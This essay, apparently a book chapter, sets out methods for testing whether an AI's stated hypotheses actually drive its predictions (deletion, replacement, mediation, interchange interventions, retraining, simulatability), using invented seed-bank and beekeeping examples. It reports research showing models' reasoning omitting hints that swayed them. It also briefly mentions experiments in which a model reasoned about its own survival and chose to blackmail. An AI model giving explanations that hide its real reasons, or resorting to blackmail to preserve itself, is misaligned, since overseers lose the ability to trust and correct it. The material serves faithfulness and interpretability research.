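A seed bank dries seeds before freezing them, and it asks a Scientist AI for the probability that a dried seed from a rare tree will sprout. The AI states the hypothesis "80% of this tree's fresh seeds sprout, and drying doesn't harm them". Taking the hypothesis as true, it predicts 0.80. An intervention test checks whether the hypothesis drives the prediction by changing the hypothesis and comparing the new prediction with the one the change implies.

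Suppose the only plausible rival is "80% of the fresh seeds sprout, but drying kills five in every eight of those", which implies 0.80 × 3/8 = 0.30. Suppose also that the network gives the original hypothesis a probability of 0.84 and the rival 0.16. If nobody tells the network which is true, it should answer 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.72.

The table lists six tests, from least to most demanding. They address different causal claims: that the hypothesis affected a given answer (run-time influence), that it shaped the network's weights (training influence), or that it matches the network's internal steps (internal correspondence).

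| Test | What the tester does | Causal claim | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes the hypothesis | Run-time influence | The estimate moves from 0.80 to about 0.72 |
| Negate | States that drying does harm the seeds | Run-time influence | The estimate falls clearly |
| Paraphrase | Writes "dehydration leaves the seeds unhurt" | Run-time influence, through meaning and not wording | The estimate stays near 0.80 |
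| Replace | States the rival | Run-time influence | The estimate moves to about 0.30 |
| Alter the representation | Changes numbers inside the network | Internal correspondence | The estimate changes as it would if the hypothesis had changed |
| Retrain | Removes the hypothesis from the world model, regenerates the training data and trains a new network | Training influence | The new network's estimate matches the remaining theories |

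### Editing the words

Deleting a hypothesis is a quick test, similar to the one Lanham and colleagues ran when they cut chains of thought short. But the correct change in the prediction is often small. If the network gave the original hypothesis a probability of 0.99, deleting it should move the prediction only from 0.80 to 0.795. A tester who saw no change couldn't tell whether the network was ignoring the hypothesis or already gave it a high probability.

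Negating the hypothesis should change the prediction more, and it also shows when a network is merely reacting to familiar words. But a hypothesis like "drying harms the seeds" doesn't specify how many seeds die, so the tester knows only which way the estimate should move.

Paraphrasing the hypothesis should not change the prediction, so a network that ignores the hypothesis will also pass this test. The test is mainly useful for interpreting the results of other edits. If rewording alone moves the estimate from 0.80 to 0.70, a shift of 0.08 after another edit is weak evidence that the network responded to the change in meaning.

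Replacement is the most informative of the four because the rival gives the tester a number to aim for.

All four require the hypothesis to be part of the network's input, as it is in a mediated answer. A tester could also add the rival hypothesis to a question that the network answers in one pass. This would show whether the network can use a hypothesis someone gives it, but not whether it used one for its original answer.

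### Sixteen percent of the way

Suppose the tester replaces the original hypothesis with the rival, marks the rival as true, and the network's estimate becomes 0.72. The estimate should have fallen from 0.80 to 0.30, a drop of 0.50, but it fell by only 0.08, which gives a score of 0.08 / 0.50, or 16%. A network that fully used the rival would score about 100%. A score of zero would suggest that the hypothesis doesn't affect the estimate, as with the bridge whose repair estimate was 0.80 whether or not its cables had corroded.

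Even 16% overstates the rival hypothesis's effect. The network would have answered 0.72 with no hypothesis, so removing the original explains the whole change and the rival added nothing. A tester can notice this by running the deletion test alongside the replacement test.

One question isn't enough to judge a network, because the network might have stored unusually many records about this tree, or its estimate might have moved by chance. The tester should use many questions, including some where the rival hypothesis ought to raise the estimate. Otherwise, a network that lowered its estimate after every edit would appear to be responding to the content of the rival hypotheses.

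The way the tester averages the results also matters. Suppose there are three questions:

| Seed | Required change | Actual change | Share of the required change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tree | −0.50 | −0.08 | 16% |
| Orchid | +0.30 | +0.24 | 80% |
| Grass | −0.02 | +0.03 | −150% |

The average of the three percentages is −18%, which is absurd. The grass needed almost no change, so a small fluctuation became a huge percentage. Adding up the movements before calculating a percentage is better. The estimates moved 0.08 + 0.24 − 0.03 = 0.29 in the right direction out of a required 0.82, or 35%. The tester should still report the separate results, because the combined figure doesn't show that the network mostly used the rival for the orchid but not for the tree.

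As a control, the tester can make an irrelevant edit, such as changing the year in which a botanist first described the tree from 1902 to 1911. If edits like this lower the estimate by 0.05 on average, at most 0.03 of the 0.08 reflects the rival's content, and the score drops to 6%. The test protocol in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) has a similar condition for changes to a model's internal states, requiring the real intervention to have a clearly larger effect than the strongest of several sham ones.

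### Counting small shifts

Recording only yes-or-no answers would have hidden the drop from 0.80 to 0.72, since both figures mean "probably yes". Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *The Probabilities Also Matter* to an earlier test of language models, in which researchers insert a word into a question and, if the model's answer changes, check whether its explanation mentions the word. That test can count a word as important if it moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, but not if it moves the probability from 1% to 49%.

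They measured the total variation distance instead, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers:

distance = ½ × sum over answers of |P(answer before) − P(answer after)|

For a yes-or-no question, this equals the change in the probability of "yes", so the seed bank's result would be 0.08. In one of the paper's examples, a Llama 2 model had to judge whether the horses in a sentence were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the model's probabilities by 0.7, and the model's explanation mentioned the inserted word.

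The researchers then calculated the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. A score of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship. These are the results for the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Task | Answer-changing words that the explanation left out | Correlation between shift and mention |
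|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29% | 0.41 |
| Which sentence violates common sense | 70% | 0.17 |
| Multiple-choice common sense | 24% | 0.08 |

The multiple-choice explanations scored best on the older measure, but they tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned words that mattered about as often as words that didn't. An explanation that copied the whole question would never leave anything out, yet it wouldn't show readers which words mattered.

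The models are old and the researchers inserted only single adjectives and adverbs, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The argument for using probabilities applies even more strongly to a Scientist AI, which outputs only a probability. The distance needs one adjustment, though, because it ignores direction. A rise from 0.80 to 0.88 would also count as 0.08, even though the rival should have lowered the estimate.

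### Changing the facts that a hypothesis names

When the input contains no hypothesis, a tester can still change the fact the hypothesis concerns. For example, the seed bank could ask about a seed that nobody had dried. If the network's one-pass estimate depends on the possible harm from drying, it should rise from 0.72 to 0.80.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment for language models. Their system collects 30 responses to a prompt and looks for something unexpected in them. An investigating model then edits the prompt to find the cause, collecting 30 new responses after each edit. An investigation of 10 to 15 edits cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model.

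In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function that multiplies a random fraction by one number, rounds down and adds another. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually claimed that the range stopped at 9. The programmer had named the two inputs "max" and "min", and the edits showed that these names misled the model:

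| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both inputs "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what the inputs do | 73% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |

Removing the surrounding code works as a control because it changed a lot of text but hardly affected the error. Renaming "max" alone removed 70 percentage points of error, and renaming "min" alone removed 80. These add up to more than the 87 points there were to remove, so such effects shouldn't be read as shares of a cause. The two names misled the model mainly in combination.

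The same method can refute a stated reason. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues examined whether Claude Opus 4.8 could predict the results of such tests without running them. They gave it a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if by 15 or less. Opus gave an effective edit a higher probability than an ineffective one 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

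Access to tools that read Gemma's internal activations didn't improve this. The causal link appeared explicitly in the output of one tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The researchers didn't let Opus alter the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment.

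They also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Opus. But a different model, trained on the same data about a model's behaviour, predicted that behaviour just as well as the model itself did, so they found no sign that a model had special access to the causes of its own responses. Asking a Scientist AI whether its estimate would change is therefore probably no substitute for changing the hypothesis and checking whether the estimate changes.

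### How much of an effect passes through the hypothesis

A network can respond correctly to its hypothesis and also to something the hypothesis leaves out. Mediation analysis measures both effects by changing the question and splitting the resulting change in the prediction into a part that passes through the hypothesis (the indirect effect) and a part that doesn't (the direct effect).

Suppose the seed bank adds that the tree grows in a swamp. The network now thinks it more likely that drying kills the seeds, and lowers the probability of the original hypothesis from 0.84 to 0.44. It also lowers its estimates given each hypothesis, from 0.80 to 0.75 and from 0.30 to 0.25, for some reason that it doesn't state. The tester combines the old and new figures in four ways:

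| Probability of the original hypothesis | Estimates given each hypothesis | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.72 |
| New | Old | 0.44 × 0.80 + 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.52 |
| Old | New | 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.67 |
| New | New | 0.44 × 0.75 + 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.47 |

The total effect of the swamp is −0.25. The indirect effect is 0.52 − 0.72 = −0.20 and the direct effect is 0.67 − 0.72 = −0.05, so 80% of the effect passes through the hypothesis. The indirect and direct effects add up exactly to the total here because the gap between the two estimates stayed at 0.50. They would not have if the swamp had also changed how much drying mattered.

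The direct effect may be justified. Seeds from swamps might often carry a fungus, and the network would be right to take this into account. But a reader who sees only the drying hypothesis wouldn't know that the fungus affected the prediction. Mediation analysis helps find such unstated influences, though only the ones a tester thinks to vary.

Zaman and Srivastava used this method to show that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* follows the influence sentence by sentence. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a reasoning model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers selected a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times, then did the same with the first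 two sentences, and so on. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they copied more sentences. No single sentence accounted for most of the effect, so a test that removed one sentence at a time could easily have missed it.

A model's stated reasoning can also have almost no effect on its answer. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) describes replacing a model's internal states at the words of its reasoning and comparing the damage with that from matched replacements elsewhere. In some cases there was almost no difference, even though the reasoning looked plausible. The reasoning tended to have a stronger effect in models tuned for reasoning than in larger models without such tuning.

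A hypothesis and a prediction may also agree because both depend on the same internal features. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identified features that a model used in both its written reasoning and its prediction. Disabling these shared features had, on average, 88% of the effect of disabling all the features that mattered to the prediction. Disabling several control sets of features had much smaller effects. But the shared features mattered about as much when the model answered without written reasoning. This is some evidence that the reasoning and the prediction depend on the same features, but little evidence that the written text produced the answer.

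### Swapping part of the internal state

Researchers can test internal correspondence more directly with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the state it would have had with another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the sum in a particular place, and then adds the third.

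The researchers would run the network on 1, 2 and 3, for which the answer is 6. They would also run it on 4, 5 and 6, and copy whatever is in the supposed storage place for the sum of the first two numbers from this run into the first one. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If every possible swap gives the answer that the hypothesis implies, the place holds that sum and the network uses it as the hypothesis describes. A probe alone couldn't show that the network uses the sum.

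The test can separate several possibilities at once. Suppose 80% of fresh pine seeds sprout and drying doesn't harm them, while 40% of fresh acorns sprout and drying kills five in every eight of those. The network predicts 0.80 for a dried pine seed and 0.40 × 3/8 = 0.15 for a dried acorn. A researcher copies the state that supposedly represents the effect of drying from the acorn question into the pine question. Three results would be easy to interpret:

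- At 0.30, which is 0.80 × 3/8, the network combines the acorn's reaction to drying with the pine's own rate, as the hypothesis implies.
- At 0.15, the researcher has probably copied the whole answer.
- At 0.80, the network doesn't use that state for this question.

Geiger's team tried the method on two networks that judged whether one sentence followed from or contradicted another, using sentences full of words like "every", "some" and "not". One network, based on the language model BERT, got 88% of the test questions right, and the swaps showed that it partly followed the logical structure the researchers had proposed. The other, an older type of network, got 46% right and showed no such structure.

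Real networks seldom match a hypothesis perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, measures how close the match is by the share of swaps that give the answer the hypothesis implies. For a network that outputs probabilities, it would be more informative to measure how far the swaps move the probabilities, as a share of the movement the hypothesis requires.

It is hard to know which part of the network's state to swap, because the network may spread the effect of drying across thousands of numbers. Researchers therefore train a mapping that translates the state into the hypothesis's variables and back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the same task. The main conditions are that no layer loses information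 about the input, each layer can produce every possible output, and the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. They used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a task in which one of two friends gives something away and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible mapping, untrained models with random weights passed 100% of the swaps for an algorithm that solves the task. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after training. In another experiment, a small untrained network passed more than 80%, so the mapping had evidently learned to solve the tasks itself.

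Allowing any kind of mapping risks false matches like these, which simple linear mappings didn't produce. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score on the naming task only when the model was fully trained. But a network may store some information in a non-linear form, so researchers who allow only linear mappings risk missing a real match.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show the mapping would work on new inputs, and describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the problem to an old philosophical argument that almost any physical object would count as running any computation if the choice of mapping were free enough. They think the best way to study which mappings to allow is through generalisation and prediction.

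Testers could choose the type of mapping in advance, fit it on some species, test it on quite different ones, and then repeat the procedure on an untrained network. If the untrained network gets a similar score, the score reflects the mapping and is not evidence about the seeds.

Developers might avoid searching for where a network represents a mechanism by choosing the place themselves. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses interchange interventions during training to make a network's internals behave like a given causal model. This seems practical for a few mechanisms that developers know beforehand, but much less so for a Scientist AI that keeps proposing new ones.

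### Retraining without the hypothesis

Training influence is the claim that takes the most resources to test. In the 2025 design, a network trained on cases simulated from both hypotheses would output 0.72 in one pass.

The developers would remove the original hypothesis from the world model and generate new cases. If they simulated 1,000 dried seeds, the rival hypothesis would generate all of them, and 300 would sprout. A new network trained on these cases should give an answer of about 0.30, and its answers to questions about bridges or lakes should match the old network's.

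The world model may find the hypothesis again, since it still fits the data, so the developers have to block it and any close equivalent. If they also train the network on real records, it can learn the same pattern from those. With 1,000 real seeds, of which 720 sprouted, its training data would include 1,020 sprouting seeds out of 2,000, and it would predict 0.51. The estimate would have moved by 0.21, which is 50% of the required 0.42. This would mean that the records could supply half of the answer without the hypothesis, not that half of the original answer came from the hypothesis.

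The developers also need controls, because two networks trained on identical data from different random starting weights will differ a little, and so will two networks whose training data differ only in some unrelated theory. Each comparison requires another full training run, so nobody is likely to do this for every hypothesis in a large system, but it would be feasible with a small network and a few dozen theories.

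### When a test misleads

A network may react to an edit because the edited text reads strangely. Siegel and colleagues had a language model screen their insertions and kept only the most sensible 20%. In the blackmail experiments of *Thought Branches*, about 25% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the next part of the model's reasoning, compared with 11% of sentences the model wrote itself. A tester could similarly have the Explainer generate many statements and pick one that expresses the rival hypothesis. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that machine-written text has its own hidden patterns, which a model could exploit, so using both handwritten and generated statements would be sensible.

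The answer 0.72 looked like a failure when the tester marked the rival hypothesis as true. If the prompt had said only that a botanist believes the rival, the network would have been right to reject it and answer 0.72, because it gives the rival a probability of 0.16. The 2026 design distinguishes facts from people's claims, and a replacement test has to state the rival as a fact.

Today's language models don't reliably follow a premise that contradicts what they learned in training. In another of Karvonen's cases, a user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. Qwen3-8B wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. When the researchers replaced his name with a fictional one, the count fell to 3.

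Invented names therefore help. The seed bank could ask about a tree that doesn't exist, so that no stored record would contradict the rival hypothesis. But a network whose predictions follow the rival for an invented tree might not follow it for a real one, so the tester needs both versions. It also helps to choose rivals that the network doesn't rate as extremely unlikely. A probability of 0.16 is fine, but if the network gives the rival one chance in a billion, training has probably taught it very little about what would follow if the rival were true.

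When researchers delete a statement from a model's reasoning, the model may produce it again later. *Thought Branches* therefore regenerates the reasoning until the statement's content no longer appears anywhere. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts. A simple deletion test had made every type of sentence seem about equally important to the model's decision to blackmail, but sentences in which the model formed a plan stood out as more important once the researchers made sure the content was gone.

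If a tester deletes the drying hypothesis, the Explainer might propose "this tree's seeds tolerate low moisture" in the next round, so the tester also has to block statements with the same meaning. Blocking them won't remove the same information from the weights. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models may still predict a text's sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. An unchanged estimate therefore wouldn't show that the hypothesis contributed nothing, because other information could have made up for its removal.

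Some changes in a prediction may be random variation. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a single run should never count as definitive evidence, and note that even removing a comma can change a model's output. Karvonen's team took 30 responses for each version, ignored effects between 15 and 50 percentage points, and had an agent repeat each edit in its own way. About 90% of the results held up.

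For the seed bank, suppose that repeated runs of the same mediated answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.04. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2, or about 0.057, so chance alone would produce a shift of 0.08 or more about one time in six. With 25 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.011, and a shift of 0.08 is seven times that. The tester could then be confident that the edit had moved the estimate, but by much less than the required 0.50.

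## Can someone else reach the prediction from the hypothesis alone?

In a re-derivation test, the tester gives the stated hypothesis and the question to a solver that did not produce them, then checks how close the solver's probability comes to the system's. This test requires only what the system displays, whereas changing a hypothesis requires access to the system's input, internals or training.

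In an invented example, a beekeepers' association asks a Scientist AI in October which of 600 colonies will die over the winter. The AI gives a probability for each colony and states the hypothesis "five in six colonies with more than 3 mites per 100 bees die, and five in six of the others survive". The test has four steps:

1. The tester fixes the wording of the hypothesis before choosing the colonies.
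2. The solver receives each colony's records, including its mite count, and gives a probability without seeing the hypothesis.
3. A fresh copy of the solver, or a different group of people, receives the same records with the hypothesis and answers again.
4. The tester compares both sets of answers with the system's probabilities and, in spring, with what happened.

If the system averages several theories, as in the hospital example, the solver needs all of them and their weights.

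*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes nearly the same test, in which an independent model receives only an explanation and tries to reproduce the original system's decision. Nobody has yet run such a test on a Scientist AI.

### Scoring the solver

Log loss penalizes forecasters for giving low probability to what happened. For each colony, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of 0.91 gets a penalty of 0.09, one who gave it 0.50 gets 0.69, and one who gave it 0.09 gets 2.41.

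Half of the 600 colonies die. Without the hypothesis, the solver cannot interpret the records, so it always gives a probability of 0.50. With the hypothesis, it gives 0.83 (five in six) to the outcome that the mite count favours. For simplicity, the full system always gives 0.91 to the outcome it predicts.

| Forecaster | Probability of the favoured outcome | Colonies where that outcome occurred | Average log loss |
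|---|---|---|---|
| Solver without the hypothesis | 0.50 | 300 | 0.69 |
| Solver with the hypothesis | 0.83 | 500 | 0.45 |
| Full system | 0.91 | 546 | 0.30 |

The hypothesis improves the solver's score by 0.24, and the full system improves on the same starting point by 0.39:

share = (0.69 − 0.45) / (0.69 − 0.30) = 0.24 / 0.39 ≈ 62%

The hypothesis therefore accounts for about 62% of the improvement. This percentage is an illustration, not an established measure, but similar measures have been published. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) defines the "simulatability" of an explanation as a solver's performance with the explanation minus its performance without it. *REV* (2022) evaluates written explanations using information theory. Mayne and colleagues divide the solver's gain by the gain that perfect prediction would give. The beekeepers divide by the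 system's own gain instead, because nobody can forecast a winter perfectly and the hypothesis shouldn't lose credit for deaths that the system couldn't foresee either.

The 62% measures how well the solver predicted the colonies, not how closely it matched the system. The solver favoured the wrong outcome for 100 colonies and the system for 54. The two could have favoured the same outcome for as many as 554 colonies, if the solver made all of the system's mistakes plus 46 of its own, or as few as 446, if they shared no mistakes. The score is 62% either way, so the tester should also report how closely the solver's probabilities match the system's.

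The share can exceed 100%. A solver that scored 0.25 with the hypothesis would have improved by 0.44, or 113% of the system's improvement. The system would then have stated a better hypothesis than its own predictions reflected. Similarly, in Qiu and colleagues' puzzles with made-up words, GPT-4's rules gave better answers when a program applied them than GPT-4 gave directly.

### Choosing a solver

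A program gives the cleanest test because it has no knowledge of its own, but someone must make the hypothesis exact before the program can apply it.

Having people make the predictions can show whether a hypothesis helps its intended readers, but they may become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people guessed how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions related to one it had already answered. Seeing GPT-4's explanation raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

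Another language model can answer thousands of questions cheaply. It should be trained differently from the AI scientist, because a close relative may have the same unstated knowledge and fill in what the hypothesis left out. A language model may also be a poor substitute for a person. The one Hong and Roth used as a solver matched people's guesses only about 60% of the time.

The main difficulty with using people or language models for this test is that they fill gaps from their own knowledge. An experienced beekeeper already knows that mites kill colonies, so she might score 0.48 without the hypothesis and 0.45 with it. For her, the hypothesis accounts for 0.03 of the system's 0.18 improvement, or 17%. Both percentages are correct, because the hypothesis tells someone who knows nothing about bees a great deal but adds little to what a beekeeper knows. A tester who saw only her score of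 0.45, and not the 0.48 baseline, would attribute to the hypothesis accuracy that came from her own expertise.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that an explanation can be almost irrelevant when the solvers are language models. The solvers had to predict how a classifier would label texts, such as which profession it would assign to someone based on a short biography. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so a solver that always gave the correct label would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, solvers matched it more than 70% of the time with no explanation and no examples of its behaviour, which means they shared at least 40% of its mistakes.

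Adding explanations usually changed little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another used academic terms such as "professor" and "scholarship". The solver's average score was 0.712 with either method. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. All the solvers had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning, so larger models may make better use of explanations.

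### Keeping the solver's knowledge out

The tester can disguise the names so that the solver has to work from the stated rule. The colonies become "units", the mite count becomes "P", and the hypothesis becomes "five in six units with P above 3 fail".

However, a solver may still learn what the disguised names stand for. Poché and colleagues replaced the professions with labels such as "Class_0" and added an explanation that only linked each label to its real name. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat every other concept-based explanation they tested because it let the solver use its own knowledge again. The beekeepers could measure this effect by giving one solver only the key to the disguised names, without the hypothesis. If that solver also scored 0.45, the score could not be credited to the hypothesis.

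Replacing a hypothesis's terms with code words can also make a good hypothesis look less useful than it is. "Mites shorten the lives of the bees that keep the colony warm" helps a reader who knows that colonies need warmth, but the reader can't apply that knowledge when the terms are disguised.

An invented domain prevents leaks more thoroughly, because nobody has prior knowledge of it to recover. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) uses a small universe of geometric figures and treats an explanation as something that lets another mind predict phenomena it has never experienced. In *BoxingGym* (2025), an AI "scientist" runs experiments and writes an explanation of limited length, and an AI "novice" uses it to make predictions without running any experiments. The association could simulate winters for an invented insect. A good result would show that the AI tends to write complete hypotheses,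 but not that its hypothesis about real mites is complete.

Weaker solvers usually know less, so explanations can help them more. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. But a weak solver may also be unable to apply what it reads. Claude 2, for example, was often unable to apply its own rules for the made-up words. It is best to use several solvers and report each one's score with and without the hypothesis.

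### What a success proves

A high score shows that the hypothesis is sufficient for the prediction, but not that the system used it. The hospital's records-driven system would score perfectly even though it ignored the theories it displayed. *The Alien Space of Science* is therefore too optimistic in claiming that a decorative explanation won't make the original output predictable.

A network could also ignore the mite counts and judge the colonies from photographs of their bees, because mites leave many bees with deformed wings. As with the fruit grower's AI that went by the date, only cases where the two methods disagree would reveal this, such as colonies where a beekeeper had just killed the mites but the damaged bees were still alive. To include such colonies, the tester must first realize that the network might be using the photographs. A more direct way to test whether the network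 uses the hypothesis is to change the hypothesis and see whether the prediction changes.

Sufficiency is still valuable because, if the association has evidence for the hypothesis, it can defend its forecast to a sceptical member without mentioning the network, which is what the justificatory standard requires.

An explanation can also help a solver predict the answer by giving it away. "This colony will die because mites have weakened it" lets the solver copy the prediction without learning anything. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Peter Hase and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the solver's gain separately for explanations that leaked the answer and those that didn't, then giving the two groups equal weight. Leakage was also the strongest predictor of how highly crowd workers rated an explanation. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations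 in NLI* (2022) warns that the correction can fail when leaks are very common. In one of Hase's models, about 86% of explanations leaked.

The beekeepers have some protection because they fixed a single hypothesis before choosing the colonies, and one sentence can't contain 600 separate answers. A Scientist AI that wrote a new explanation for every colony would need the correction.

### What a failure proves

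When the solver falls short of the system, as it did here by 0.15, the cause may be a weak solver, a vague hypothesis or unstated knowledge. The tester can check for these in that order.

The tester checks for a weak solver by giving it an explanation that should work. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) included such a check in the most similar published test for scientific hypotheses. An AI explained why a planned change to a machine-learning experiment should affect the result. One such change was to describe molecules by larger fragments when predicting whether they are toxic. A language model then forecast the size of the effect from a description of the experiment alone, from the description and its matching explanation, or from the description and an explanation written for another experiment.

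Across 336 cases, the researchers could not confirm that the matching explanations made forecasts more accurate. In the 72 cases about toxicity, the average error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the matching explanation and 0.0202 with a borrowed one. The borrowed explanations in these cases came from nearly identical experiments, so they could be expected to do about as well as the matching ones. In a separate set of 40 cases, the researchers wrote an explanation of a mechanism they knew to be at work, and the average error fell by 2.6 percentage points. The forecaster could evidently use a good explanation, so the weakness probably lay in the explanations the AI wrote.

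Ning and colleagues scored forecasts against the experiments' results rather than against predictions by the AI that wrote the explanations. Their findings therefore indicate how useful the hypotheses were, but they don't show whether that AI relied on them.

Once the tester knows that the solvers are competent, disagreement among them suggests that the hypothesis is vague. If the AI had stated only that "colonies with many mites often die", one solver might take "many" to mean 2 per 100 bees and "often" to mean a probability of 0.60, while another might choose 6 and 0.90. The tester can ask the AI for the missing numbers and repeat the test, and if the solvers then agree, vagueness caused the disagreement.

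Some hypotheses can only narrow the answer. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model explaining that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of the opening day of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but not how it will be worded. Similarly, a vague hypothesis about mites may justify "more likely than not" without justifying a probability of 0.91.

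Solvers can agree and still be wrong. In the toxicity cases, matching explanations brought repeated forecasts 64.5% closer together and borrowed ones 59.1%, without a clear gain in accuracy. But if competent solvers apply a precise hypothesis in the same way and the system's answers differ from theirs, unstated knowledge is the likely cause.

The tester can then look for what the disputed colonies have in common. Suppose most of them have few mites but less than 12 kilograms of honey, and the AI predicts that they will die. Adding "colonies with less than 12 kilograms of honey usually starve" improves the solver's score from 0.45 to 0.33, and the share rises to 0.36 / 0.39, or 92%. The added statement closes most of the gap, though the AI may have used something else that correlates with a shortage of honey. If nobody can find a statement that closes the gap, the AI may have picked up a pattern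 that it can't put into words.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

Researchers have studied a similar question about language models, namely whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to related questions. They call this "counterfactual simulatability". Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to measure it for free-form explanations in ordinary language. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The model passes if it gives that answer, even though the answer is wrong.

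GPT-4 answered that a BLT, which contains bacon, would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. When the researchers then asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no, which contradicts its earlier explanation.

The observers had to follow the explanation wherever it applied, and could use common knowledge only to fill in what it left out. For example, if the explanation was "omnivores can use chopsticks", they should infer that the model would answer yes when asked whether pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. They should infer nothing about chopsticks from "omnivores can eat meat", and the researchers dropped questions that the explanation didn't help answer.

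On general-knowledge questions, the observers' inferences matched GPT-3.5's answers about 77% of the time and GPT-4's 81% to 84% of the time. As a check, the researchers made the models explain answers they had rejected, and the match fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how well it predicted the model's answers.

Chen and colleagues did not measure how often observers would have guessed correctly without any explanation. On yes-or-no questions, someone who knows the facts can often predict a good model's answer. We therefore can't tell from the 84% how much the explanations contributed.

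### A more favourable result

Mayne and colleagues added that baseline in February 2026, by having five solvers guess each model's answers both with and without its explanation. The cases came from seven public datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the case a model explained and the case the solvers had to predict differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Their measure is:

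normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the solvers' average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of about 35% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across the 18 models, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%. No solver could have reached 100%, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated a maximum gain of 78% and measured a gain of 36%.

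These figures look much better than those from experiments with planted hints, which models often left out of their reasoning. Most of the difference comes from what the two methods count, so the same model could do well on one test and badly on the other. In a hint experiment, an explanation fails if it omits one particular influence, such as a professor's opinion, that changed the answer. An explanation in Mayne's test gets credit for anything that helps a solver, so one that mentions a patient's chest pain gets credit even if it leaves out two other influences. Chest pain is also a respectable reason for a diagnosis, and models have seen many human explanations that cite such reasons, whereas few people would cite a professor's guess.

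Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint experiments will become less informative because they depend on models being easily misled, and newer models are misled less often. Their own test will still work with these models, since any sensible model should change some answers when a patient's details change.

### What critics could answer

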